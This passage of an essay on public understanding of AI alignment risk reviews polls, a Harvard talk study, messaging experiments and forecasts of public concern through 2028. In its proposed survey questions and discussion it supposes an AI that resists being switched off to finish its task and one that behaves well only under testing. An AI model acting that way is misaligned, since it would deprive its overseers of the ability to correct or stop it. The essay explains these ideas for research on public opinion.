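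Surveys about science have the same problem with evolution. When the US General Social Survey asked in 2012 whether human beings developed from earlier species of animals, about half of Americans said yes. When the question for another group began with "according to the theory of evolution", nearly three quarters said yes. So roughly a quarter of Americans seem to know what the theory says without believing it.

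A search found no question of this kind about AI risk. We can only estimate how well the public understands the argument that alignment is hard from polls on related subjects, which cover some of the five propositions much better than others.

### What people think a chatbot does

The best data is on whether people know that engineers train AI rather than write it line by line. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults multiple-choice questions about chatbots. They published the raw answers, which *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses. Most respondents (86%) knew that chatbots write and answer questions in text. Only 39% knew that an AI learns to write by reading huge amounts of text. Another 33% thought programmers had written down rules for how to write, and 23% thought people had typed in answers to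 millions of questions.

A third of Americans, then, believed nearly the opposite of the proposition. They presumably think alignment only requires developers to be careful, and that if an AI misbehaves, someone wrote a bad rule that should be deleted.

People did worse when asked what an AI does when it answers a question. Only 28% said it guesses which words should come next, while 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a prewritten script, and 6% thought a human writes the replies. Frequent users knew more than others about how AI learns, but they did no better on this question, with 27% answering correctly.

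Even 28% may flatter the public. With four options, people who know nothing and pick blindly will be right a quarter of the time. The usual correction for *k* options is

share who know = (share correct − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

which gives 0.03/0.75, or 4%. That is probably too low. The formula assumes that everyone who doesn't know guesses evenly, and here the database answer drew more than twice as many people as the script. People who are sure of a wrong answer don't make lucky guesses. The true share is therefore somewhere between 4% and 28%.

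The "correct" answer is also disputable. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) lists next-token prediction as one of the six (a token is a word or a piece of one). A chatbot does produce its text one piece at a time. But developers also train it on tasks that reward good results, so knowing that it "guesses the next word" tells us little about what it has learned to pursue. The question about how AI learns is the better one for alignment, and the public also does better on it.

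A test of whether people understand alignment should avoid the word "alignment", because people can understand an idea without knowing the term for it. In the Searchlight data, 51% knew what it means for an AI to "hallucinate", while 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind. Two months later, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey et al., 2026), a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults, found that 47% had heard people say that AI can hallucinate, but 74% agreed that even a definitive answer from an AI might be wrong.

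### The other four propositions

The nearest evidence on whether people understand that a system may learn to pursue something its makers did not intend is also from Wisconsin. Eom and colleagues asked whether generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". About 42% at least somewhat agreed, 33% disagreed and 25% did neither.

If the 42% meant their answer literally, they have ruled the proposition out. But someone could agree and mean only that ChatGPT does nothing until you type something. Respondents had also just read a description of generative AI that called it "a tool", which may have made a few of them more likely to agree.

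In the same survey, 70% agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended consequences. But the proposition is about unintended aims. A person can expect AI to have harmful side effects, just as cars caused smog, without having considered that it might have aims nobody intended.

Many Americans also fear that AI is fundamentally uncontrollable, according to Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center, whom Wiblin interviewed about Pew's surveys. This seems inconsistent with the public's belief that AI does only what it is told. Part of the explanation may be that different people hold the two beliefs. People who call AI uncontrollable may also mean that nobody can control the companies or the scammers, but nobody has asked them whether they do.

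Polls give no better evidence that people understand why good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use. Only 22% of the Wisconsin respondents agreed that generative AI can make the right decisions without human supervision, and 53% disagreed. This distrust is healthy, but it concerns a product that makes mistakes people can see. The alignment worry is about a system that makes no mistakes while people are watching but might behave differently when they aren't. I found no poll that asks the public about such a system.

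No public poll turned up either on whether people understand why many different goals would give an AI a reason to keep power. The closest thing is a survey of experts. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with a background in machine learning and got 111 replies, mostly from academics. Of these, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for this argument, or had heard only the name. (The paper's summary puts the share who had heard of it at only 21%, which doesn't match its results table.) A third said the same about the alignment problem. If people with a background in machine learning often don't know the argument, it would be surprising if many members of the public did.

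About half of the experts (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control "will spontaneously emerge" in advanced AI. This claim also differs slightly from the argument, which doesn't assume that an AI has a drive to survive. An expert could have agreed for much the same reason as Denise.

The last proposition is that people might get no chance to correct a mistake. Field asked whether "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and 35% of the experts agreed. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, safety researchers averaged 1.3 and academics 2.9. The two groups were much closer on self-preservation, at 3.7 and 3.4. Only about ten safety researchers took part, most from a single fellowship, so these gaps are rough estimates. Still, they suggest that experts disagree less about whether an advanced AI would seek to keep running than about whether people could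 stop it.

No such figure exists for the public. The AI Policy Institute found that a large majority want a guaranteed off switch, but voters could want one either because they think it would settle the matter or because they have heard that a working one might be very hard to build.

Field also found that the experts who worried least knew the fewest safety concepts, and concluded that communication should start with the concepts. That may be right, but the worry may have come before the knowledge, since people tend to read about what worries them. People who work in AI safety presumably chose the job because they were worried.

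### Agreeing about today's AI and not about tomorrow's

The last two propositions matter mainly for systems that don't exist yet, so whether people take them seriously depends on whether they expect such systems. In August 2026 Anthropic compared its staff's expectations with the public's. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults, and 1,334 employees answered the internal poll, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*.

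Anthropic's staff and the American public disagreed much less about what AI can already do than about what it will soon be able to do. Roughly a quarter of each group thought AI could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. Nine in ten employees thought AI would be able to do this by the end of 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of Americans said AI would never be able to do it, while no more than 2% of staff said so for any task.

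Anthropic sells AI, and its valuation depends on what people expect AI to do, as TecnoAndroid points out. Its employees may well be too optimistic about the pace of AI progress, but who is right about that hardly matters when testing whether people understand alignment. Someone who thinks AI will never run a scientific study has no reason to care how one would align a superintelligence, however clearly a researcher explains it. Some people who seem not to understand why alignment is hard probably just doubt that the problem will ever come up.

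Using AI seems to change people's expectations more than their understanding. Among Americans who regularly use it at work, 56% expected it to handle at least seven of the study's eight tasks by 2030, twice the share among people who had never tried it. Yet in the Searchlight data, the regular users were as likely as everyone else to think a chatbot looks up its answers.

In September, 44% of the 7,613 adults Morning Consult surveyed expected a Nobel-level AI by 2030, up five points in a month, which is far more than chance would produce in samples this large. People could raise their estimate of what AI will be able to do without learning anything about how to align it, and the large comparisons of experts with the public don't show whether they have learned this. The wide differences that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) highlights are about employment, the economy and healthcare.

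### Four questions that would fill the gap

Measuring understanding isn't especially difficult. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026), 162 students explained in their own words, before and after a lesson, why language models sometimes write nonsense. The researchers sorted the explanations into categories and counted the mentions in each. Misconceptions, such as the belief that the model searches the web, fell from 37 to 10.

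Multiple choice is cheaper, but it can easily test vocabulary instead of understanding. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) checked whether participants had followed an explanation of how these models work. Its question on how models generate text has good wrong answers, including "by using search engines" and "by following a complex set of strict rules". Another question asks for the name of the mechanism a model uses to follow context. A person could understand that mechanism without remembering that it is called "attention".

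These four questions would cover the five propositions. Each asks for the reasoning of people who are worried, so a respondent who disagrees with them can still get full marks.

1. "A chatbot keeps giving dangerous advice. Why can't its engineers just find the faulty line of code and fix it?" *Model answer:* Because nobody wrote its behaviour as lines of code. It came out of training, and it is spread across billions of numbers that people mostly can't read. *Tempting wrong answer:* The company keeps the code secret.

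2. "An AI passes every safety test its makers give it. Some researchers say this doesn't prove it is safe. What reason do they give?" *Model answer:* It may have learned to do what gets good marks, which is not always what its makers wanted, and the difference may show only in a situation the tests didn't cover. *Tempting wrong answer:* The company may have faked the results.

3. "Suppose someone tells an AI far more capable than people to design a better battery. Some researchers say it might resist being switched off. Why?" *Model answer:* It can't design the battery if it is off. It doesn't need feelings or a wish to live. *Tempting wrong answer:* It would become conscious and be afraid to die.

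4. "When today's AI goes wrong, its developers correct it. Why might that not work with an AI much smarter than people?" *Model answer:* The first serious failure could leave the AI able to stop them. *Tempting wrong answer:* It would be too expensive to fix.

The pollster should ask about people's beliefs before asking these questions, because YouGov found that naming a particular cause of extinction makes people more concerned. The questions should avoid the word "superintelligence," since federal agencies now use it for all AI. Half the sample could write their own answers and the other half pick from a list, to see how much the list helps. In fairness to the optimists, a longer survey would also ask why some researchers expect alignment to be manageable.

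The guessing formula also helps to set the threshold for public understanding. An earlier threshold was that half of people should pick a correct reason from a list. If the list has four options and people who don't know guess evenly among them, a score of 50% means that about a third of the public knows a correct reason.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people went to a book talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The talk lasted about 13 minutes. For the next 35 minutes, Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned Soares and put counterarguments to him, and then the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 audience members gave before and after.

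The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges. The average estimate, calculated from the midpoints of these ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, but most people (61%) did not change their answer.

| How much they had heard or read before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
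|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

(One more person had heard nothing.) The four groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't just catching up with the others. Confidence also rose, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale for the whole audience and by 0.8 for those who had known only a little. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

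The pattern is clear, but it comes from a small number of people. The middle ranges were 20 points wide, so if nine of the fifteen newcomers each ticked the next box up, the average would rise by 12 points. The fall among the experts amounts to two people changing their answers.

The audience was also unusual. Before the talk, its members put the risk at about 50%, while the median AI researcher answering a similar question in 2023 said 5%, though the researchers weren't told to assume that companies would go unimpeded. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, which had no comparison group that heard a different talk and no follow-up survey a month later.

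The bigger limitation is that none of the questions tests knowledge. People rate how likely the disaster is, how much it matters and how sure they are of their estimate. On the first two, a higher answer means agreeing more with the speaker. The third shows only how firmly people hold their estimate, whether it is high or low. A newcomer who understood why a battery-designing AI might resist being switched off and one who came away thinking that machines will hate us could both give higher answers, and the results wouldn't distinguish between them.

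It can also misclassify people who do understand. During the conversation, Kestin raised the argument that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human text. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to evaluate such arguments. If so, an expert whose estimate went down may have understood the conversation better than anyone else there.

They read the rise in confidence as a sign of greater clarity. It might be, but feeling that you understand something is a poor guide to whether you do. In experiments from 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then had them write out how the devices work. After trying, people rated their own understanding lower. The Harvard participants didn't have to write an explanation. Adding the battery question before and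 after the talk would have taken each person about two minutes, and the study could then have measured understanding as well as persuasion.

### Do messages about extinction move anyone?

Even if a talk can persuade people who chose to hear it, a message aimed at everyone else may not work. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction don't work, and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. They give three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a story about AI rapidly improving itself feels unreal. Finally, people engage most easily with things that affect their own lives, and no one has experienced an AI takeover.

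If that is right, explaining the warning better would not help much, because people who avoid talking about death won't listen to an explanation of AI goals and off switches.

The paper tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages and asked which would be most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and which would be least likely. Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

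This is decent evidence about which messages people prefer, but it doesn't show what they would do, because nobody had the chance to sign anything. The method also only compares the six themes with each other, so a theme can finish last even if all six would work.

Each theme was judged on only three messages. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the whole theme. Without it, people picked the mental health messages as best and worst about equally often. A badly written message about extinction could have pulled down that theme too, although Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the theme matters more than the wording.

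The abstract also overstates the results. It calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but the theme ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Transformer's statement that extinction ranked last among the public's worries in every group may come from this test, which measured how well messages performed, not what people worried about.

The experiment does not test the psychological explanation, as Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge when they call their use of the theories "inferential". Nuclear war is the obvious difficulty, because it also involves mass death and yet it produced a mass movement. They reply in a footnote that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of cities, so the danger was not abstract to them. That is plausible, but it implies that familiarity matters more than death does, in which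 case extinction messages might begin to work once AI has done something frightening that everyone remembers.

The fieldwork came eleven months before Coxon's blunt post about extinction drew its enormous audience in September 2026. The size of that audience weakens the idea that most people cannot bear to look at such a message. It doesn't refute the paper, because people can pay attention to a message without being mobilised by it.

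### What climate change teaches about information

Climate change researchers have been studying for much longer whether more information increases understanding, and whether more understanding increases concern. In the best-known study, published in *Nature Climate Change* in 2012, Dan Kahan and colleagues tested 1,540 American adults on scientific knowledge and numerical reasoning. The results were discouraging. People who scored higher were no more worried about climate change, but they were more divided. Among people suspicious of regulation, high scorers worried less than low scorers, while among people with egalitarian views they worried more.

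Michael Ranney and Dav Clark published seven experiments on public understanding of global warming in 2016, and the results are encouraging. They found that almost no Americans could explain that sunlight warms the ground, the warm ground gives off infrared radiation, and greenhouse gases absorb some of that radiation on its way out. Teaching people for 2 to 45 minutes improved their understanding, and the improvement lasted. The teaching also made people, including conservatives, more willing to accept that climate change is real, while misleading statistics made them less willing.

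These results conflict less than they seem to. Kahan and colleagues measured general scientific ability and compared different people, while Ranney and Clark taught people one specific thing and measured how their views changed. A 2016 survey in six countries by Jing Shi and colleagues also suggests that the kind of knowledge matters. People who knew more about the causes of climate change were more concerned about it, but people who knew more about the physics of carbon dioxide were not.

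This suggests that a short, well-chosen explanation can teach people why AI alignment might be hard, but that news coverage alone probably won't. Americans had been hearing about global warming for more than 25 years when Ranney and Clark found that hardly anyone could say how it works, and a month of headlines about a resignation contains much less explanation than those years of coverage did.

It is less certain that understanding alignment would make people more worried about AI. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree on what causes warming, so people who learn more about it move closer to a settled answer. Alignment is still disputed, and some people who learn more about it will side with Garriga-Alonso. A campaign that taught the subject honestly would have to accept that some of its best students would become less worried.

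### Is the gist enough?

Voters decide about vaccines, bridges and interest rates without understanding any of them in depth. On this view, people only need to understand that AI companies are building something they may not be able to control, and that someone independent should therefore check it first. The best precedent is the ozone layer, where action didn't require the public to know any chlorine chemistry. In the 1970s Americans heard that gases from spray cans were destroying a shield that protected them from the sun. Many stopped buying the cans, the United States banned most uses of the gases in aerosols in 1978, and a treaty to phase them out followed in 1987.

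People can worry about a risk without understanding its cause. In the early 1990s, Ann Bostrom and colleagues interviewed people in Pittsburgh about global warming. Many were worried, but they often confused it with the hole in the ozone layer and named spray cans as a main cause, though most American spray cans had not contained ozone-damaging gases for over a decade. They were applying a remedy that had worked for the ozone layer to a different problem. Most of the solutions they proposed were about pollution in general, and few had much to do with carbon dioxide or energy use.

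Worry about AI could go astray in similar ways.

| What someone believes | The remedy that follows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers write the AI's rules | Make them add a rule against harming people | Nobody writes the behaviour as rules |
| AI does only what people tell it | Keep it away from criminals and enemies | A well-meaning user with a harmless task could still lose control of it |
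| AI will come to resent us | Never let it become conscious | The argument for power-seeking doesn't depend on feelings |
| We can always turn it off | Require an off switch | A capable enough system may have a reason to stop anyone using it |

Some of these remedies are useful anyway. Keeping AI away from terrorists is a good idea, and an off switch works on systems that can't interfere with it, including most of what companies sell today. But people who get one of these remedies may believe the problem is solved. Trippenbach and colleagues see the same risk in their own strategy. They hope that anger over chatbots and children will lead to independent audits and testing before release, but they warn that reform could stop at age limits and content warnings, which would calm the public without reducing the larger danger.

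People can also support a good remedy for a poor reason. Someone who wants outside testing only because he can't stand billionaires is still backing a rule that would restrain a company building a superintelligence, and his vote counts as much as Garriga-Alonso's.

A rough understanding of the problem is probably enough when the proposed measure is a good one, as it was with ozone. It stops being enough when two measures compete and the weaker one sounds tougher. Suppose a senator offers voters either a law requiring an off switch in every data center or one requiring outside tests before a company trains its next model. The off switch may sound tougher. To see why the tests might matter more, a voter needs to understand only two of the five propositions, that nobody writes an AI's behaviour directly and that there may be no second chance. In August 2025, a third of Americans believed the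 opposite of the first, and there is no figure for the second.

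## Forecasting what public awareness will look like

People who follow AI closely have tended to expect the public to start caring sooner than it did, so a new forecast is likely to be too early as well.

### Forecasts with a number attached

The easiest forecasts to score predict what share of Americans will name technology, the category closest to AI, when Gallup asks each month what the country's most important problem is.

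*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected predictions from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus answered the same question in *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra made a prediction for December 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025), which opened in June 2025, extends furthest into the future.

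| Forecaster | Month | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median respondent, Binksmith and colleagues | December 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% |
| Metaculus users | December 2025 | 1.15% | About 0.6% |
| Cotra, Planned Obsolescence | December 2026 | 2%, probably between 1% and 7% | 1% in September |
| Metaculus users | January 2028 | 11.7% at one point, 19.3% at another | Not due |

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored the first of these. The median respondent expected the share to rise about fivefold in a year, from roughly 0.4%. It rose to about 0.6%, and even that increase may be due to rounding, because Gallup publishes whole percentages. A few respondents predicted more than 5%, some because they thought lost jobs and AI safety would become pressing public concerns that year.

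The same people did not overestimate AI in general. They were about right on most tests of AI ability, and they expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion when the real figure was $30.4 billion. But they misjudged how other people would react. Three quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction, and they may have assumed that such worries would spread quickly. Still, people who are worried about AI can forecast public concern well. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the project's own staff did particularly well on this question, and that group included Daniel Kokotajlo, who is as worried as anyone.

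Cotra's forecast of 2% could still come true, but it looks high. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* puts the category at 1% in both monthly polls after July, and the second poll probably overlapped with the first days of the September alarm.

Cotra also expected optimists about AI to outnumber pessimists by about 4 points at the end of 2026, as they had in a poll by David Shor, reasoning that AI products were improving many people's lives. That forecast was probably too optimistic. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 18% of Americans expect AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next ten years, while 42% expect a negative one. Gallup found that 47% of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, up 11 points in a year. Neither pollster asked Shor's question, so the forecast has not been formally disproven yet.

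The forecasts for January 2028 are much bolder. To reach even 11.7%, the category would have to grow about twelvefold from its September level in 16 months. AI would then match immigration's level in July 2026, or that of the nuclear arms race in January 1986. If the category kept growing as it has since late 2024, it would reach about 2%. Some Metaculus users urge caution because even the biggest issues score low, citing inflation at 9% and democracy at 5%.

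### Forecasts that are harder to score

In late 2024, Seth Herd argued in the post *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI* that public opinion might change suddenly. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. Herd thought people were calm because chatbots act only when prompted and have no lasting goals. An AI that acted on its own would look far more dangerous, and fear would spread from a few people to their friends, as it did with COVID. Herd's ideal trigger was a clumsy AI agent that caused some damage but could not take over.

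The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 came very close to this, but the largest burst of attention followed a person's resignation two months later. Attention shifted suddenly, but opinion mostly did not, judging by Quinnipiac's repeated question about harm and good. Herd gave no date or size for the shift, so almost any outcome except permanent calm would fit the prediction.

A commenter under the post was more specific, predicting that 10–50% of people would want to ban AI "at any cost" and that the parties would split, with Republicans for speed and Democrats for safety. The range is so wide that a result outside it would be unlikely. The 30% in Quinnipiac's poll who want development stopped until safety can be evaluated fall within it, but they would accept AI once someone had shown it was safe. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) tested the closest match to "at any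 cost", a statement that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits, and found that 49.5% of Americans disagreed. The prediction about the parties fits Trump and Sanders fairly well, but it fits voters only loosely and doesn't fit the Republicans who sponsored bills on loss of control.

The commenter also thought the backlash might fade if AI made goods cheaper, because voters hate rising prices more than unemployment. So far, the dislike of rising prices has hurt AI, because the price people most associate with it is their electricity bill.

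In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington in late 2026. A search found no protest of that size by early December. The Pro-Human Assembly drew nearly 300 people to a ballroom. In the scenario, 25% of Americans approve of the leading AI company in July 2027 and 60% disapprove. It is too early to check that prediction, but it seems plausible because three quarters of Americans already have little or no trust in the industry's leaders.

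Forecasts about the midterms were more accurate about data centers. State of AI Report's *Predictions* includes a forecast that opposition to data centers would sway some of the 2026 elections. Because the report went to press before the vote, it graded this forecast as partly right. The victories of Sherrod Brown and Gina Hinojosa have since strengthened the case. Senior congressional staff in both parties were more doubtful when Punchbowl News surveyed them in April. They underestimated how many voters would call the issue a major factor, but they were probably right that few would rank it near the top.

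Prediction markets add little. Manifold's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* lists a related market that gives a 53% chance that the American public will consider AI a bigger threat to human existence than climate change by the end of 2028. Manifold's *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2026, according to Gallup?* shows another that gives a 50% chance that AI will be a top-three issue for voters in 2028. Manifold markets use play money and often open at 50%, so a figure near 50% may only mean that few people have bet. The first question is also too vague, because the answer depends on how people are polled. Climate change is probably well ahead when people list causes of extinction themselves, but the two are about level when a pollster asks directly.

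Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who takes the risk seriously, made the gloomiest prediction about awareness. He warned in 2023 that the alarm of that year could look foolish by 2028 if dangerous AI turned out to be more than a decade away. Leaders who had spoken up would be embarrassed and harder to persuade just as the real danger approached. Some readers replied that AI would keep doing impressive things, so nobody would feel misled. Others answered that impressive, useful products would make AI seem harmless.

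A mild version of the warning came true in 2024, when YouGov's measure of concern fell by ten points. Since then, the readers who expected continued unease have seemed closer to right, because chatbots became part of daily life and concern returned stronger than before. The period the prediction covers ends in two years.

### Extending the Observatory's line

The Existential Risk Observatory's series on unprompted awareness is the only one long enough to extrapolate. In that series, awareness rose from 7% in December 2022 to 34% in the summer of 2026.

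A straight line through percentages would eventually pass 100%, so it is better to work in log-odds. The log-odds of a share *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 at 50%, negative below that and positive above it. A share whose log-odds rise by the same amount every year follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again near the top. The calculation below assumes that the latest survey took place in August.

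1. Convert the readings. 7% becomes −2.59, 24% becomes −1.15 and 34% becomes −0.66.
2. Find the yearly gain. From the first reading to the last it is 1.92 over 3.67 years, or 0.52 a year. From December 2025 to August 2026 it is 0.49 in eight months, or 0.73 a year.
3. Add one year's gain to −0.66. The results are −0.14 and 0.07.
4. Convert back with 1/(1 + e^−*x*). The forecasts for August 2027 are 47% and 52%.

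The closeness of the two answers offers little reassurance, because each depends on just two surveys of 300 people. Sampling error alone gives the 47% a 95% range of 39% to 55%. The range for the 52% is 34% to 69%, which is wide enough to include the possibility of no change.

The method's own record is a better reason for caution. The predictions below are the ones it would have made at each earlier point, using only the readings available at the time.

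| Forecast made in | For | Slope since the start | Slope between the last two readings | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | April 2024 | 45% | 45% | 15% |
| April 2024 | December 2025 | 34% | 21% | 24% |
| December 2025 | August 2026 | 30% | 28% | 34% |

The first row shows the worst forecast. Extrapolating the surge after ChatGPT would have predicted three times as many people naming AI a year later as actually did. The latest reading also follows a surge, which the Observatory tentatively attributes to faster progress in AI and a summer of news about rogue agents. A line fitted to all five readings, which gives less weight to the last one, reaches 43% in August 2027.

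The S-curve can't hold for long in any case. By August 2028 it would put AI on 60% of lists with the slower slope and 69% with the faster one. Even climate change, after decades of coverage, appeared on only 58% of British lists. Each list has only three places, so AI has to displace something else to get onto one, and the S-curve doesn't account for this.

The Observatory's survey may also overstate how many Americans would name AI unprompted. It found 24% in 2025, when YouGov's better sample suggested perhaps 9%. If the ratio between the odds in the country and the odds in the Observatory's survey stays the same, 34% in that survey corresponds to about 14% of Americans, and a forecast of 47% to about 21%. This correction is crude, but it means that the share of Americans who would name AI could remain below the threshold of a quarter even if the forecast for the survey is correct.

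### The nuclear freeze and COVID

Earlier alarms give some idea of how fast public concern can rise and how long it lasts. The nuclear freeze campaign is a close match in substance because, like warnings about superhuman AI, it concerned a catastrophe that most people had never experienced. In 1980 Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Two years later perhaps a million people rallied for disarmament in New York, and voters in eight of nine states approved freeze measures. The House of Representatives endorsed a freeze in 1983. Ronald Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 states the following year, and the movement soon faded.

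The nuclear freeze campaign took about two years to peak and about two more to lose most of its force. Worry about nuclear war outlasted the marches, as Gallup's January 1986 poll showed. If AI followed the same course from September 2026, a popular movement would peak around 2028. That estimate is optimistic for the AI movement, because the freeze campaign had local chapters and huge crowds, while the campaign against superintelligence has had enormous view counts but small marches.

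People react much faster to a danger they can see, as COVID showed. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who named the coronavirus as the country's most important problem rose from 13% in March 2020 to 45% in April, a gain of 1.7 in log-odds. At its average pace in the Observatory's series, awareness of extinction risk from AI would take more than three years to gain as much.

The decline took longer. Concern about the virus rose again with new waves of infection, but by the spring of 2022 it was in single digits. Gallup (2026) found that less than 0.5% of Americans named any disease as the top problem in July 2026. Worry about the economic damage fell over a similar period. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) shows that 50% of Americans called unemployment a very big problem in June 2020, 41% in April 2021 and 23% in May 2022, by which time most of the lost jobs had come back.

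Herd is therefore right that opinion can turn within weeks. But in March 2020 schools closed, hospitals filled and people knew someone who was ill. In September 2026, most Americans could hear that AI might kill them without seeing any other change in their daily lives. COVID is a good guide to how a serious AI accident would affect public opinion, but not to how another alarming post would.

Neither case supports the faster extrapolation, because neither alarm kept rising for long without new events. A reasonable central forecast for the Observatory's question in the summer of 2027 is about 40%, with a four-in-five chance that the result falls between 30% and 50%. Under the rough correction above, 40% would correspond to about 17% of the country.

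### What could bend the path

**Visible accidents** matter most because they can move opinion fastest. An accident would have the greatest effect if it hurt people outside the technology industry and investigators clearly blamed an AI acting on its own. A hospital system that fails for a week would frighten more people than a break-in at a software company. But if criminals had used the AI, the incident would mostly strengthen fear of misuse, which is already the more common fear.

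**Job losses** would make AI a higher priority without necessarily making people think about extinction. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worry about technology making their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who call unemployment a very big problem rose from 25% in February 2025 to 36% in April 2026. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (Blue Rose Research, 2026) reports that 79% worry that the government has no plan for industries that AI displaces. A bad recession could therefore move AI up Gallup's list without changing the Observatory's figure.

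**Party cues** can change public concern a lot even when the problem changes little. The federal budget deficit, for example, has been enormous under both Donald Trump and Joe Biden. According to Pew Research Center, the share of Republicans who called it a very big problem rose from 49% in June 2020, with Trump in office, to 71% in April 2021, with Biden in office. Among Democrats, the share fell from 45% to 31% over the same period, then reached 66% by April 2026, with Trump back in office.

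If AI becomes a partisan issue, voters may likewise worry more about it when the other party is in charge. The commenter's forecast that Republicans will favor speed and Democrats will favor safety might then hold only while a Republican is president. Climate change is a less encouraging precedent, because the parties moved apart on it and stayed apart.

**Warnings that fail to come true** could discredit the people who gave them, and some of the 2026 warnings have early dates. Dario Amodei's concern was that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, a period that ends by September 2027. Jacob Coxon's "by the end of the decade" runs until 2030. A warning of a 10% risk can be right even if nothing happens, since nothing should happen nine times out of ten, but few people judge warnings that way. Successful prevention can also look like a false alarm. Programmers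 spent years fixing the millennium bug, but many people remember it as a panic about nothing.

**Benefits that people value** have the opposite effect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 57% of Americans expect AI to help medical research, compared with 24% for government and 19% for the economy. A cancer drug that everyone credited to AI would make it harder to win support for a pause, since patients would be waiting for the next drug. It might do less to ease fears of superintelligence. Daily chatbot users are already about as worried about AI as everyone else, and a machine that can outdo the world's best cancer researchers would also be evidence that superhuman AI is possible.

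### Four scenarios for the end of 2028

The percentages below are judgements based on the record of past forecasts and the two historical cases. The Observatory's figures apply to its own unusual sample.

| Scenario | Chance | What polls show at the end of 2028 | Early signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow climb | 45% | 35–55% name AI in the Observatory's survey; 1–4% name technology in Gallup's | The Observatory's next reading is at least 34%; each new incident brings the subject back into the news |
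| Fade | 20% | The Observatory's figure is below 35%, and Gallup's is back under 1% | The next reading is below 26%; the 2027 deadlines pass quietly; presidential candidates drop the subject |
| Jobs take over | 20% | At least 5% name technology or AI in Gallup's survey, mostly because of work | More than 45% call unemployment a very big problem; politicians who once spoke of losing control now speak of layoffs |
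| Shock | 15% | Gallup's figure passes 10% within two months of an accident, then falls over the next two years | Smaller accidents that injure people or shut down services; official investigators name an AI as the cause |

The slow climb is the most likely scenario because it has been the pattern since 2022, with attention falling after each burst but not to where it started. The fade is less likely, even though new views of Coxon's post quickly dwindled, because it would need a long quiet period, which is unlikely while AI companies release more capable agents every few months.

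In the shock scenario, the public would have more influence than in the other three, but less time to learn. People would want action within weeks and would favor whatever remedy they already knew, so their prior understanding of alignment would matter most here.

Opinion could divide along party lines in any of the four cases. The first sign would be a Republican sponsor quietly withdrawing from a bill on loss of control of AI, or a presidential primary in which one party's candidates compete to appear the least worried about AI.

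### Questions a poll could settle by 2028

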